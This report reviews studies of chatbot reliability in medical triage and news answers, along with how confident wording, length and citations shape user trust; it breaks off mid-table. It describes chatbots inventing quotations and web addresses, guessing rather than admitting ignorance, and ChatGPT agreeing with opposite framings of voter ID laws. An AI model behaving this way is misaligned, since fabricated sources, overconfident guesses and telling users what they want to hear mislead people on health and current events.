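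Most of these replies contained questions as well as advice, and when a patient later announced a risky plan, such as massaging the leg, the models corrected it eight of nine times. With four cases and one run for each model, the test is too small to give a reliable error rate. Larger tests also found that models often answer before they have enough information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models 269 patient messages at different stages of a story. When the right response was to ask for more information before recommending anything, the models did so 19% of the time. A study in *JAMA Network Open*, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave several chatbots 29 cases during 2025. They tended to settle on an answer too early and were wrong 80% of the time when they had little information.

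The order of a chatbot's reply can hide the useful part. When someone typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", GPT-5.5 told them to sit down and sip water, then to call 911 if they had any of more than a dozen other symptoms, then listed common harmless causes, and only then asked whether they could walk steadily. Each piece is reasonable, but a dizzy person who stops reading after the second paragraph never reaches the question that would settle what to do. Small changes in how people describe their symptoms can also change the advice. In Bean and colleagues' trial, two people described bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

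The chatbots in the trial named 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that participants wrote down at the end, 39% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians who rated chatbot answers to patients' questions saw clear differences in quality between models, while ten laypeople rated all the models about the same. Ten people is a tiny sample, but if most people can't tell which answer is better, they will also struggle to tell which of three diagnoses in one answer is best.

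What people do after consulting a chatbot is the least well-documented step. Participants in the trial said which service they would choose, but they did not have to act on that choice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found that the evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice or seek care rested mostly on their stated intentions, which they may not carry out.

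### Missed emergencies and needless alarm

Triage errors include under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than someone needs, and over-triage, which means advising more. A single accuracy figure counts both equally, although under-triage is usually far more dangerous.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department now. It recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), and more urgent care than needed in 83 of 128 responses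 to cases that needed only home care (65%).

The 64 emergency responses came from only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when someone with diabetes lacks insulin). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health missed none of 128. It seems to handle textbook emergencies correctly but make mistakes when the danger lies in how the illness will progress.

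The over-triage was mild, as most of the 83 responses recommended a scheduled appointment and none sent a patient to the emergency department. It was also much less common when the patient had test results. ChatGPT Health over-triaged home-care cases 95% of the time when they described only symptoms, but 34% of the time when the same cases included normal findings. Telling someone with a three-day sore throat and a slight fever to get a strep test counted as an error, though many doctors might give the same advice.

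Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the 52% comes from the test's original instructions, which required an answer of one of four letters and forbade questions. They gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in different formats. On the four emergency cases behind the 52%, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions. The rate rose to 50% when a message in a patient's own words replaced the formal case and the models could answer in prose, and was 21% when they had to answer the same message with a single letter.

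In every prose answer scored as a miss, the advice was to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". The typical advice to the patient with diabetes was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient had no way to take them. About 60% of all the prose answers made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or report. A physician reviewed 23 of the answers, chosen to include hard cases, and considered 20 safe. The physician also disagreed with the original study that the asthma case required the emergency department.

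The 52% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but the replication doesn't show that they handle emergencies safely either. A conditional plan is good advice for someone who reads it to the end, owns the right meter and acts on the reading. But it leaves the decisive step to the user, and in Bean and colleagues' trial, users' own steps accounted for more of the lost correct answers than any other part of the conversation.

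Tests with more emergencies give lower and more believable rates. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, typed 150 questions about breathing and the lungs into the ordinary web versions of three chatbots in July 2026. A third of the questions described situations that needed immediate emergency care. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of 8% of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. For the other 100 questions, the published totals imply rates of about 3%, 6% and 9%. The chatbots were more than twice as likely to understate the urgency of emergencies as of the other questions, though only the less urgent questions could also have their urgency overstated.

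CARE-Bench measured both kinds of error on the same messages. The table shows how often a model failed to urge same-day or emergency care when the patient needed it, and how often it urged such care when the patient did not need it or when it should have asked for more information first.

| Model | Missed urgent need | Needless urgent advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% |
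| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% |

Models that miss fewer urgent cases mostly raise more false alarms. The ranking of the models deserves little weight. Only 51 of the messages called for urgent care, so one more miss raises a model's miss rate by about two percentage points, and a cap on reply length may have cut off advice that wordier models would have given at the end. GPT-5.5 also helped construct the cases and classified all the replies, although human reviewers agreed with 85% to 95% of its classifications in a sample.

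ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line number when a user describes suicidal thoughts, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared in only four of 14 cases. It appeared every time for a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but never when the researchers added normal blood results to his message. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to state their confidence along with their advice. The chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies 23 times, each time with high confidence. They reported high confidence in 96% of all their ratings, so the ratings would not have alerted users to these errors.

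### Whether better models have narrowed the gap

The models in Bean and colleagues' trial were at least two years old by late 2026. Current models have more medical knowledge, but that alone doesn't show that people now get better results from them. In the trial, when the models were tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but neither model's users did detectably better than the control group. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in more conversations than the other two models, but its users wrote down the fewest relevant conditions.

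Benchmark scores did not predict how well people would do. For some conditions, models scored over 80% on exam questions while their users scored below 20% on the matching story. When the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. They also did poorly on different stories than real people did. Developers who test a health chatbot on simulated patients could therefore fix the wrong problems.

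Models from 2026 still show part of the gap on the chatbot's side of the conversation. CARE-Bench compared models' answers to all of a patient's messages with their answers to the last message alone, by which time the patient had disclosed everything. GPT-5.5 was right 46% of the time across all messages and 60% of the time on the last one. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and practical, the figures were 60% and 81%. The comparison is rough, because the last message rarely requires the model to ask more questions, which is what models do worst. But GPT-5.5 does better when it has all the information, and real users seldom provide that all at once.

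Better design could shrink this part of the gap. Hua and colleagues repeated their four cases after instructing the models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. All 12 first replies then asked at least three relevant questions, and none opened with home care. A company could add such an instruction to its chatbot without training a new model, but that would not be enough by itself. One of the imaginary patients was vomiting and had skipped an insulin injection, and even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked at the start about chronic illness or regular medicines.

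The accuracy lost on the user's side is harder to predict. A chatbot that asked good questions and then gave one clear recommendation would leave people fewer chances to choose badly. But they might also ignore the recommendation, or follow it just as readily when it was wrong. Repeating the trial with current models and real people, preferably people who have the symptoms they are asking about, would test this directly. Until then, high scores on complete cases are best treated as an upper limit on the accuracy users can expect.

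### How far to trust which answer

People can place fairly high trust in a leading chatbot for general questions about a known illness or treatment. In Xiao and colleagues' test, which deliberately included many emergencies, physicians found 88% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers acceptable, 81% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 74% of Grok 4.1's. People can reasonably expect a good answer about how an inhaler works, but they should check before changing a dose, since major safety errors still appeared in 3% to 10% of answers.

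Questions about diets, supplements and unproven treatments call for more caution. For an audit in *BMJ Open*, researchers put 250 questions to five chatbots in February 2025, on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Half of the answers were poor, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026) identifies nutrition, stem cell therapies and performance supplements as high-risk topics. The audit's result is too pessimistic for ordinary use today, because the chatbots tested are old and, as AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) points out, the researchers worded their questions to push chatbots towards misleading answers. But people who have just seen a supplement advertisement may word their questions in much the same way.

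When a chatbot lists possible causes of a symptom, the list as a whole deserves more trust than any single item on it. The list will often include the right cause, provided the user has described everything that seems new or unusual, including recent travel, medicines, pregnancy and long-term illnesses. The trial gives no evidence that people can tell which item is the right one.

How much to trust a chatbot's advice about urgency depends on who is asking as well as on the chatbot. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people who ask about a symptom need care the same day, and that a chatbot makes errors at GPT-5.5's rates in CARE-Bench. It will miss about eight of the 50 and needlessly alarm about 174 of the other 950. Only about one in five of the people it sends for urgent care will need it, while 99% of those it doesn't send won't. Ignoring the alarms would still be a mistake, because they include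 about 42 of the 50 people who need same-day care.

Reassurance looks very reliable in this example mainly because few of the people asking are in danger. If all 1,000 had swollen calves after long flights, and 300 of them needed to be seen the same day, a chatbot with the same error rates would wrongly reassure 47 people, about one in 13 of those it did not send for care. The man with the sore calf should therefore trust "it's probably a strain" much less than someone who woke up stiff after gardening, even if the chatbot gives them both the same answer.

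## Who gets news from chatbots and how often the answers are wrong

About one person in ten gets news from a chatbot in a given week, and almost nobody uses one as their main source. Chatbots that search the web now answer most simple questions about recent events correctly, but longer answers often contain at least one mistake, and their links do not always support the text. Even so, people who research a political issue with a chatbot seem to learn about as much as those who use a search engine.

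### How many people use chatbots for news

The broadest figures come from the Digital News Report, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. The survey covers almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news at least weekly in early 2026, up from 7% a year before. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

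Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Tobitt (2026) notes in the trade magazine *Press Gazette* that use in the UK and the US did not change over the year. Use varies with age everywhere. In the youngest group, 17% used chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. The largest rise, four percentage points, was among people aged 25 to 34.

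People who get news from chatbots tend to follow the news closely. Among those who said they were extremely interested in news, 19% used chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who were not very interested. Use was also above average on the far left (16%) and the far right (15%), where people tend to be more interested in news. Keen readers usually have other sources, so they have a better chance than most of noticing when a chatbot's answer contradicts them.

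Other surveys mostly agree when they count the same thing. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 9% of people in six countries now use AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a much higher figure, from a survey by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The Reuters Institute counts only weekly use of standalone chatbots, whereas people asked about "AI" may also think of search engine summaries. Far more people see those summaries than use chatbots for news. In Simon's survey, 57% of respondents had seen AI-written answers in search results in the past week, although Google mostly withholds them from searches about breaking news.

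Trust in AI-generated news is low among the public and much higher among users. The Reuters Institute found that 20% of all respondents trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among users and 17% among non-users. The three chatbot figures are consistent only if users are about a tenth of the sample, which suggests that "users" means people who get news from chatbots, not everyone who has ever tried one. Simon found that 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers.

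The gap between 44% and 72% probably reflects different questions and countries. People may be warier of "news from chatbots" in general than of the answers they have received themselves. These figures don't show whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust the answers through use. People use AI more for convenience than because they trust it. In Simon's survey, 64% of respondents said they used AI because it was faster and easier, and 21% because it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

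### What people ask for, and whether they open the sources

The Reuters Institute asked people in 45 markets how they used chatbots for news. The most common use was asking a follow-up question (42%). About a third got the latest headlines (35%), asked for a summary (34%) or checked whether a source was reliable (33%), and 30% wanted help understanding a story. Summaries came first in the UK and Canada, while headlines came first in Taiwan and South Korea, where many people already get their news from aggregators. Checking sources ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where people trust the news less.

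Many conversations with chatbots about politics have little to do with the news. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people's political messages to chatbots were mostly practical. Looking up information, writing and working on documents made up 89.5% of them. Someone who asks for help with a benefits form needs correct rules more than balanced commentary.

Around 44% of people who get news from chatbots appear to click through to original sources always or often. This estimate divides the 4% of all respondents in 27 markets who click through by the 9% who used chatbots for news. Because both figures are rounded, the true share could be between 37% and 53%. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* has caused confusion by reporting that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news but "only 4 percent regularly click through to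 original sources", which implies that 96% of chatbot users rarely look at a source.

These answers are self-reported, and some people will have given the one that makes them look careful. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a lower figure, that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. So at least half of the people who get news from chatbots probably do not regularly open the sources. Those who do are more likely than users of search engines or social media to want to verify the story or find out who published it, and less likely to want more detail.

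### How a news answer goes wrong

Chatbots usually search the web before they answer a question about the news, because their training text ends before the events happened. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days on 2,100 questions about recent news from six world regions. The chatbots got 89% to 97% right with web search and 51% to 61% without it.

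The search can still return the wrong pages. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, gives examples. When the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, used a satirical column to explain why people dislike Tesla and didn't mention that the column was satire. State media are another risk. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of four chatbots, about 15% of all answers and 35% of those on foreign policy cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state. Claude cited the *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, on what form of government the United States has.

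Even when the model finds good pages, it can combine them badly. It may blend facts from articles published on different days into one account, which is especially misleading when a death toll is rising or a government keeps changing its tariffs. In May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named him as the current pope in answers to European broadcasters, and Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

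Chatbots can misquote people because the model generates quotations word by word instead of copying them from the source. The leader of a British trade union told the BBC that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity quoted her as saying they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", and added two quotations attributed to other speakers that the BBC could not find anywhere. The altered quotation kept the union leader's meaning, but a reader who repeated it would be misquoting her.

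Chatbots can also repeat a person's opinion without attributing it. When asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview in which a Czech politician gave his own view.

The links may not help a reader catch any of this. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, complained of "ceremonial citations", which look like research but do not support the claims beside them. Some chatbots made up web addresses on broadcasters' sites. Norway's NRK pointed out that a reader who followed a dead link on a divisive subject might think NRK had quietly deleted the story. In one case, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and reported that the broadcaster said he had not.

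### How often the answers are wrong

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions were all based on ones from real audiences, and the broadcasters asked them in 14 languages. Journalists at each broadcaster rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding value judgements that the source did not contain). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers they rated, and at least one problem of any size in 81%.

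| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini did so badly because of its sourcing. The four chatbots were close on accuracy, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Across all four, 14% of answers lacked important context and 6% blurred fact and opinion. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it, and Gemini had the highest rate at 20%.

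Significant errors of fact appeared in 20% of answers. The 45% figure is broader, since a correct answer with a broken link could also count as a failure. The set-up may have made sourcing look worse than it usually is, because each question began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini often credited the broadcaster without linking to it, and the EBU and BBC suggest that the request may have prompted this. The raters were also judging chatbots' use of their own employers' work, and they did not rate search results or human summaries for comparison.

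Problems were much more common on some subjects than others. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 football World Cup. Chatbots did worst when facts were changing quickly or people disagreed about how to describe them. They almost never declined to answer, refusing 17 of a larger set of 3,113 questions.

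The models have changed since then. The BBC ran a similar test in December 2024, and between the two rounds the share of chatbot answers in its tests with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the full study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the EBU's call in July for rules on AI-generated news, still cited the 2025 results.

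In 2026 tests, six chatbots with web search answered 89% to 97% of questions about fresh news correctly, but Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in about 30% of 12,542 answers. The share of answers with errors was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a mistake. A chatbot has more chances to be wrong in a long reply full of names, dates and figures than on a question with one right answer. If an answer contains 20 separate claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, about a third of such answers will contain at least one error. Many of the errors that Forum AI describes are small, such as a share price off by a few dollars. Others would badly mislead a reader. For example, Gemini put the rise in health insurance premiums in Arkansas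 at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%.

Forum AI used AI judges to mark the answers. These judges agreed with the consensus of its human experts 86% of the time, so their mistakes could noticeably shift its ranking of the chatbots. The judges classified almost a quarter of the answers as taking a political side. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left more often than right, and Grok did the reverse. When told in one prompt that voter ID laws protect democracy and in another that they threaten it, ChatGPT agreed both times.

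An answer can also change from one day to the next. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many of the answers were accurate and none repeated the central falsehoods around sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some presented old policies as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but lend credibility to conspiracy theories by leaving out context.

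A reader can reasonably trust a chatbot with web search on a settled fact, such as who won an election last month. Precise figures in long answers, quotations and the latest details of a developing story need to be checked against the source.

### Do people end up better or worse informed?

Error rates do not measure what readers come to believe, because people forget many details and the sources they would otherwise use also contain mistakes. To measure the effect on knowledge, researchers have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or an alternative.

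The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the largest such experiments. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first asked 1,147 UK residents how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

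Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, whether they used chatbots or search engines. In the researchers' statistical model, this effect was 0.26, and the effects of chatbots and search engines differed by 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users. In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither instruction detectably changed what people believed afterwards.

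The study's title is somewhat stronger than its evidence. The interval is wider than the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so a moderate difference remains possible. Chatbots might improve people's beliefs anywhere from a third less to a half more than search engines do. Still, the experiment does not support the fear that chatbots leave people misinformed on these subjects, and someone who uses a search engine instead may not end up with more accurate beliefs.

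Two smaller studies had similar results. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly gave Americans ChatGPT, Google or no help with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than those with no help and about as much as those with Google, and they understood what they had read better than the Google users did. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot that draws on California's official voter guide, and tested it on voters around the November 2024 referendums. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than people who had an ordinary digital guide. Both groups had official voter information, so the gain probably came from being able to ask questions.

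Jaidka and Furniturewala report in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that searching for news through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

The results of these experiments apply more to background knowledge than to current news. Climate change and vaccine safety are long-running subjects that a model's training text covers thoroughly, whereas the broadcasters found the most errors in fast-moving stories. Participants in the British trial spent about nine minutes on each topic, which is probably much longer than most people spend on a passing question about the news. The researchers used models from 2024, which mostly did not search the web, so the results could be better or worse with current models.

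### Corrections that readers never see

Mistakes about the news are easier for other people to catch than mistakes about someone's health. When a chatbot tells the man with the sore calf that he has strained a muscle, nobody else sees the answer, and he may never find out what was wrong. A false claim about a court ruling contradicts a public record, and rival outlets, fact-checkers and the people involved all have reasons to correct it. A newspaper that made the mistake can amend its article.

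A publisher's correction does not change a reply that a chatbot has already given. The correction appears on the publisher's page, so a reader who never opens that page will miss it unless they ask the chatbot again or see the story elsewhere. Asking again does not always work, because Full Fact found chatbots repeating false claims both before and after it had published articles debunking them. People who follow the news closely are more likely to come across the truth by chance, but EBU and BBC cite a survey in which only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

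Readers may also blame a news source for a chatbot's errors. In separate BBC research, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. The source may not know there is anything to correct, because the errors appear only in private conversations.

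## Why chatbot answers can win more trust than their accuracy earns

People who cannot check an answer, and may never find out whether it was right, have to judge it by cues on the screen, such as how sure it sounds, how long it is, whether it has links, whether it reads like something a doctor would write, and whether it agrees with them. A cue is useful if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. If it makes both look better, people trust the chatbot more but are no better at telling when to trust it.

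Most people also don't set out to test an answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people who use AI to get something done, such as choosing a car or identifying an illness. They note that people in a cooperative conversation seldom question whether what they hear is true unless something prompts them to. Few of the studies measured participants' doubts. Most recorded only what people did with the answer, so it is often unclear whether someone who followed bad advice believed it or never considered whether it was true.

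### Confident wording and long explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia. Participants read a model's answer and explanation for each question, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the model itself assigned to its answers, which they extracted from the model and never showed to participants.

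People mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 55% right. People used to chatbots doing better would naturally expect too much.

How well people told right answers from wrong ones is more revealing, because it does not depend on how hard the questions were overall. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants had more confidence in the right one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities were therefore a fairly good indication of which answers might be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of that information to readers.

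In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. They spread these styles evenly across the questions, so the wording was unrelated to how likely the answer was to be right. People's confidence still depended strongly on the wording. They evidently understood what "not sure" means, but they had no way of knowing whether the phrase was justified.

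Longer explanations also made people more confident. Across all the models, participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers, which gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. For one of the models, GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare answers had about nine. Yet participants picked out the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, so the extra text did not help them judge. The evidence that long explanations raise confidence above short ones is strong. The data were about 25 times more probable if they do than if they don't, although that ratio does not measure the size of the rise.

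Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. In one study they reviewed, people who saw explanations thought the answers were better, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on the wrong answers.

Still, it isn't clear that the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments should have followed the models less. On the exam questions, they gave their own answer after reading the model's, and the two matched 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They knew too little to do better by themselves. Too much confidence in a chatbot does harm mainly when the user has a better option than accepting its answer or guessing. The man with the sore calf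 could go to the emergency department, but he is less likely to go if a long, confident reply has convinced him that he doesn't need to.

These experiments used older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to think that readers have become better at spotting those that remain. Confident wording can help readers judge an answer if it matches the model's internal probabilities. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched those probabilities, participants were noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

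### Answers where there should be none

A chatbot can also reply that it doesn't know. If it instead gives a maximum dose for an obscure medicine, the user can't tell from the answer whether the model learned the number or guessed it.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. It consists of factual questions in fields that include health and law. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. If a model fails on 30 questions out of 100, answering 18 wrongly and declining the other 12, its hallucination rate is 60%, although only 18% of all its responses were wrong.

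In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guessing rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, had the lowest rates of any models tested, at 4%. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The November gap of more than 50 points between OpenAI's and Google's models suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that reward guessing.

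People can easily mistake the guessing rate for the chance that an answer is wrong. The first three rows of the table use figures from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test. The last row uses the test's late 2026 version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The last two columns and the last row's guessing rate are calculated from the published scores, ignoring partial answers.

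| Model | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Right, out of questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 87% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the most knowledge of any model on the test, but it still guesses on more than half of the questions outside that knowledge. Its answers are usually right because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed much less often than GPT-5 and gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, but the answers it did give were no more likely to be right. A low guessing rate therefore means fewer wrong answers, but it doesn't by itself make the remaining answers more trustworthy, because that also depends on how much knowledge the model has.

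The test uses hard questions and measures what models can recall. A chatbot that searches the web first may do much better, and questions about common illnesses are probably easier than most on the test. But whether a chatbot answers at all is a cue to its accuracy, and users can't see that this cue is more reliable in some products than in others. Someone used to a chatbot that declines when it lacks a reliable answer could reasonably take an answer as a good sign, but the same habit will mislead them if they switch to one that guesses.

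### Citations

Links and quoted sources make an answer look checkable. In the dermatology experiment with the CORA assistant, Chanda and colleagues recorded how physicians judged the sources as well as what they decided. The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They saw the cited passages with the relevant sentences highlighted, and had to mark whether each passage supported the assistant's answer before they could change their own. The researchers hid the titles of the guidelines and textbook so that a well-known name would not sway anyone.

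With the assistant's help, 37 of the physicians became more accurate and one became less accurate. Their overall rates of switching to right advice (RAIR) and holding firm against wrong advice (RSR) were almost the same, but the rates differed greatly between answers that seemed to have support and answers that did not. The table covers the 219 decisions in which only the physician or only the assistant was right at first.

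| | Switched when the assistant was right (RAIR) | Held firm when the assistant was wrong (RSR) | How often the assistant was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 84% |
| No source seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 67% |
| All | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) | 78% |

When a physician and the assistant disagreed, the assistant was right more often if the physician saw support for its answer (84%) than if they saw none (67%). The physicians reacted as if the difference were much larger, switching to the assistant's answer in 75% of cases where they saw support (108 of 144) and 25% where they saw none (19 of 75). Even with no apparent support, the assistant was right twice as often as the physician.

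Chanda and colleagues emphasise the danger of a wrong answer that seems well sourced, and the physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of those 23 cases. But the physicians also rejected 33 correct answers when they saw no support for them, possibly for that reason. In this study, they lost more correct answers when a convincing source was missing than when a misleading one was present. That balance would change with a less accurate assistant, because it would give them less good advice to reject and more bad advice to accept.

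The figures for wrong advice are imprecise, and the 35% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Finding out whether the citations themselves changed the physicians' minds would require an experiment that pairs the same right and wrong answers with good sources, irrelevant sources and no sources.

Earlier research on citations seems contradictory. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations increased people's trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. But Blanchard and colleagues conclude that sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier. Both can be true if the effect depends on whether people read the sources. The physicians had the key sentences in front of them and had to judge each passage. When they found no support for a wrong answer, they almost always kept their own. People who only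 notice the links are reassured without checking the answer. At least half of the people who get news from chatbots probably fall into this group, since they don't regularly open the sources.

Reading the source is not always enough either, because a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without answering the question. If the man with the sore calf follows a link to a hospital's page about muscle strains, he may find his symptoms described exactly. But a clot can cause the same symptoms, so the page can be accurate and still offer no evidence that he has a strain.

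### Sounding like a doctor

Readers with medical training can at least check a medical answer against what they know. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examined how people without that training judge such answers. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers. Based on those grades, 56% of the answers went into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group.

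About 100 members of the public then tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing. Another 96 rated answers without knowing their source.

| Who wrote the answer | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Share of ratings calling it valid | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
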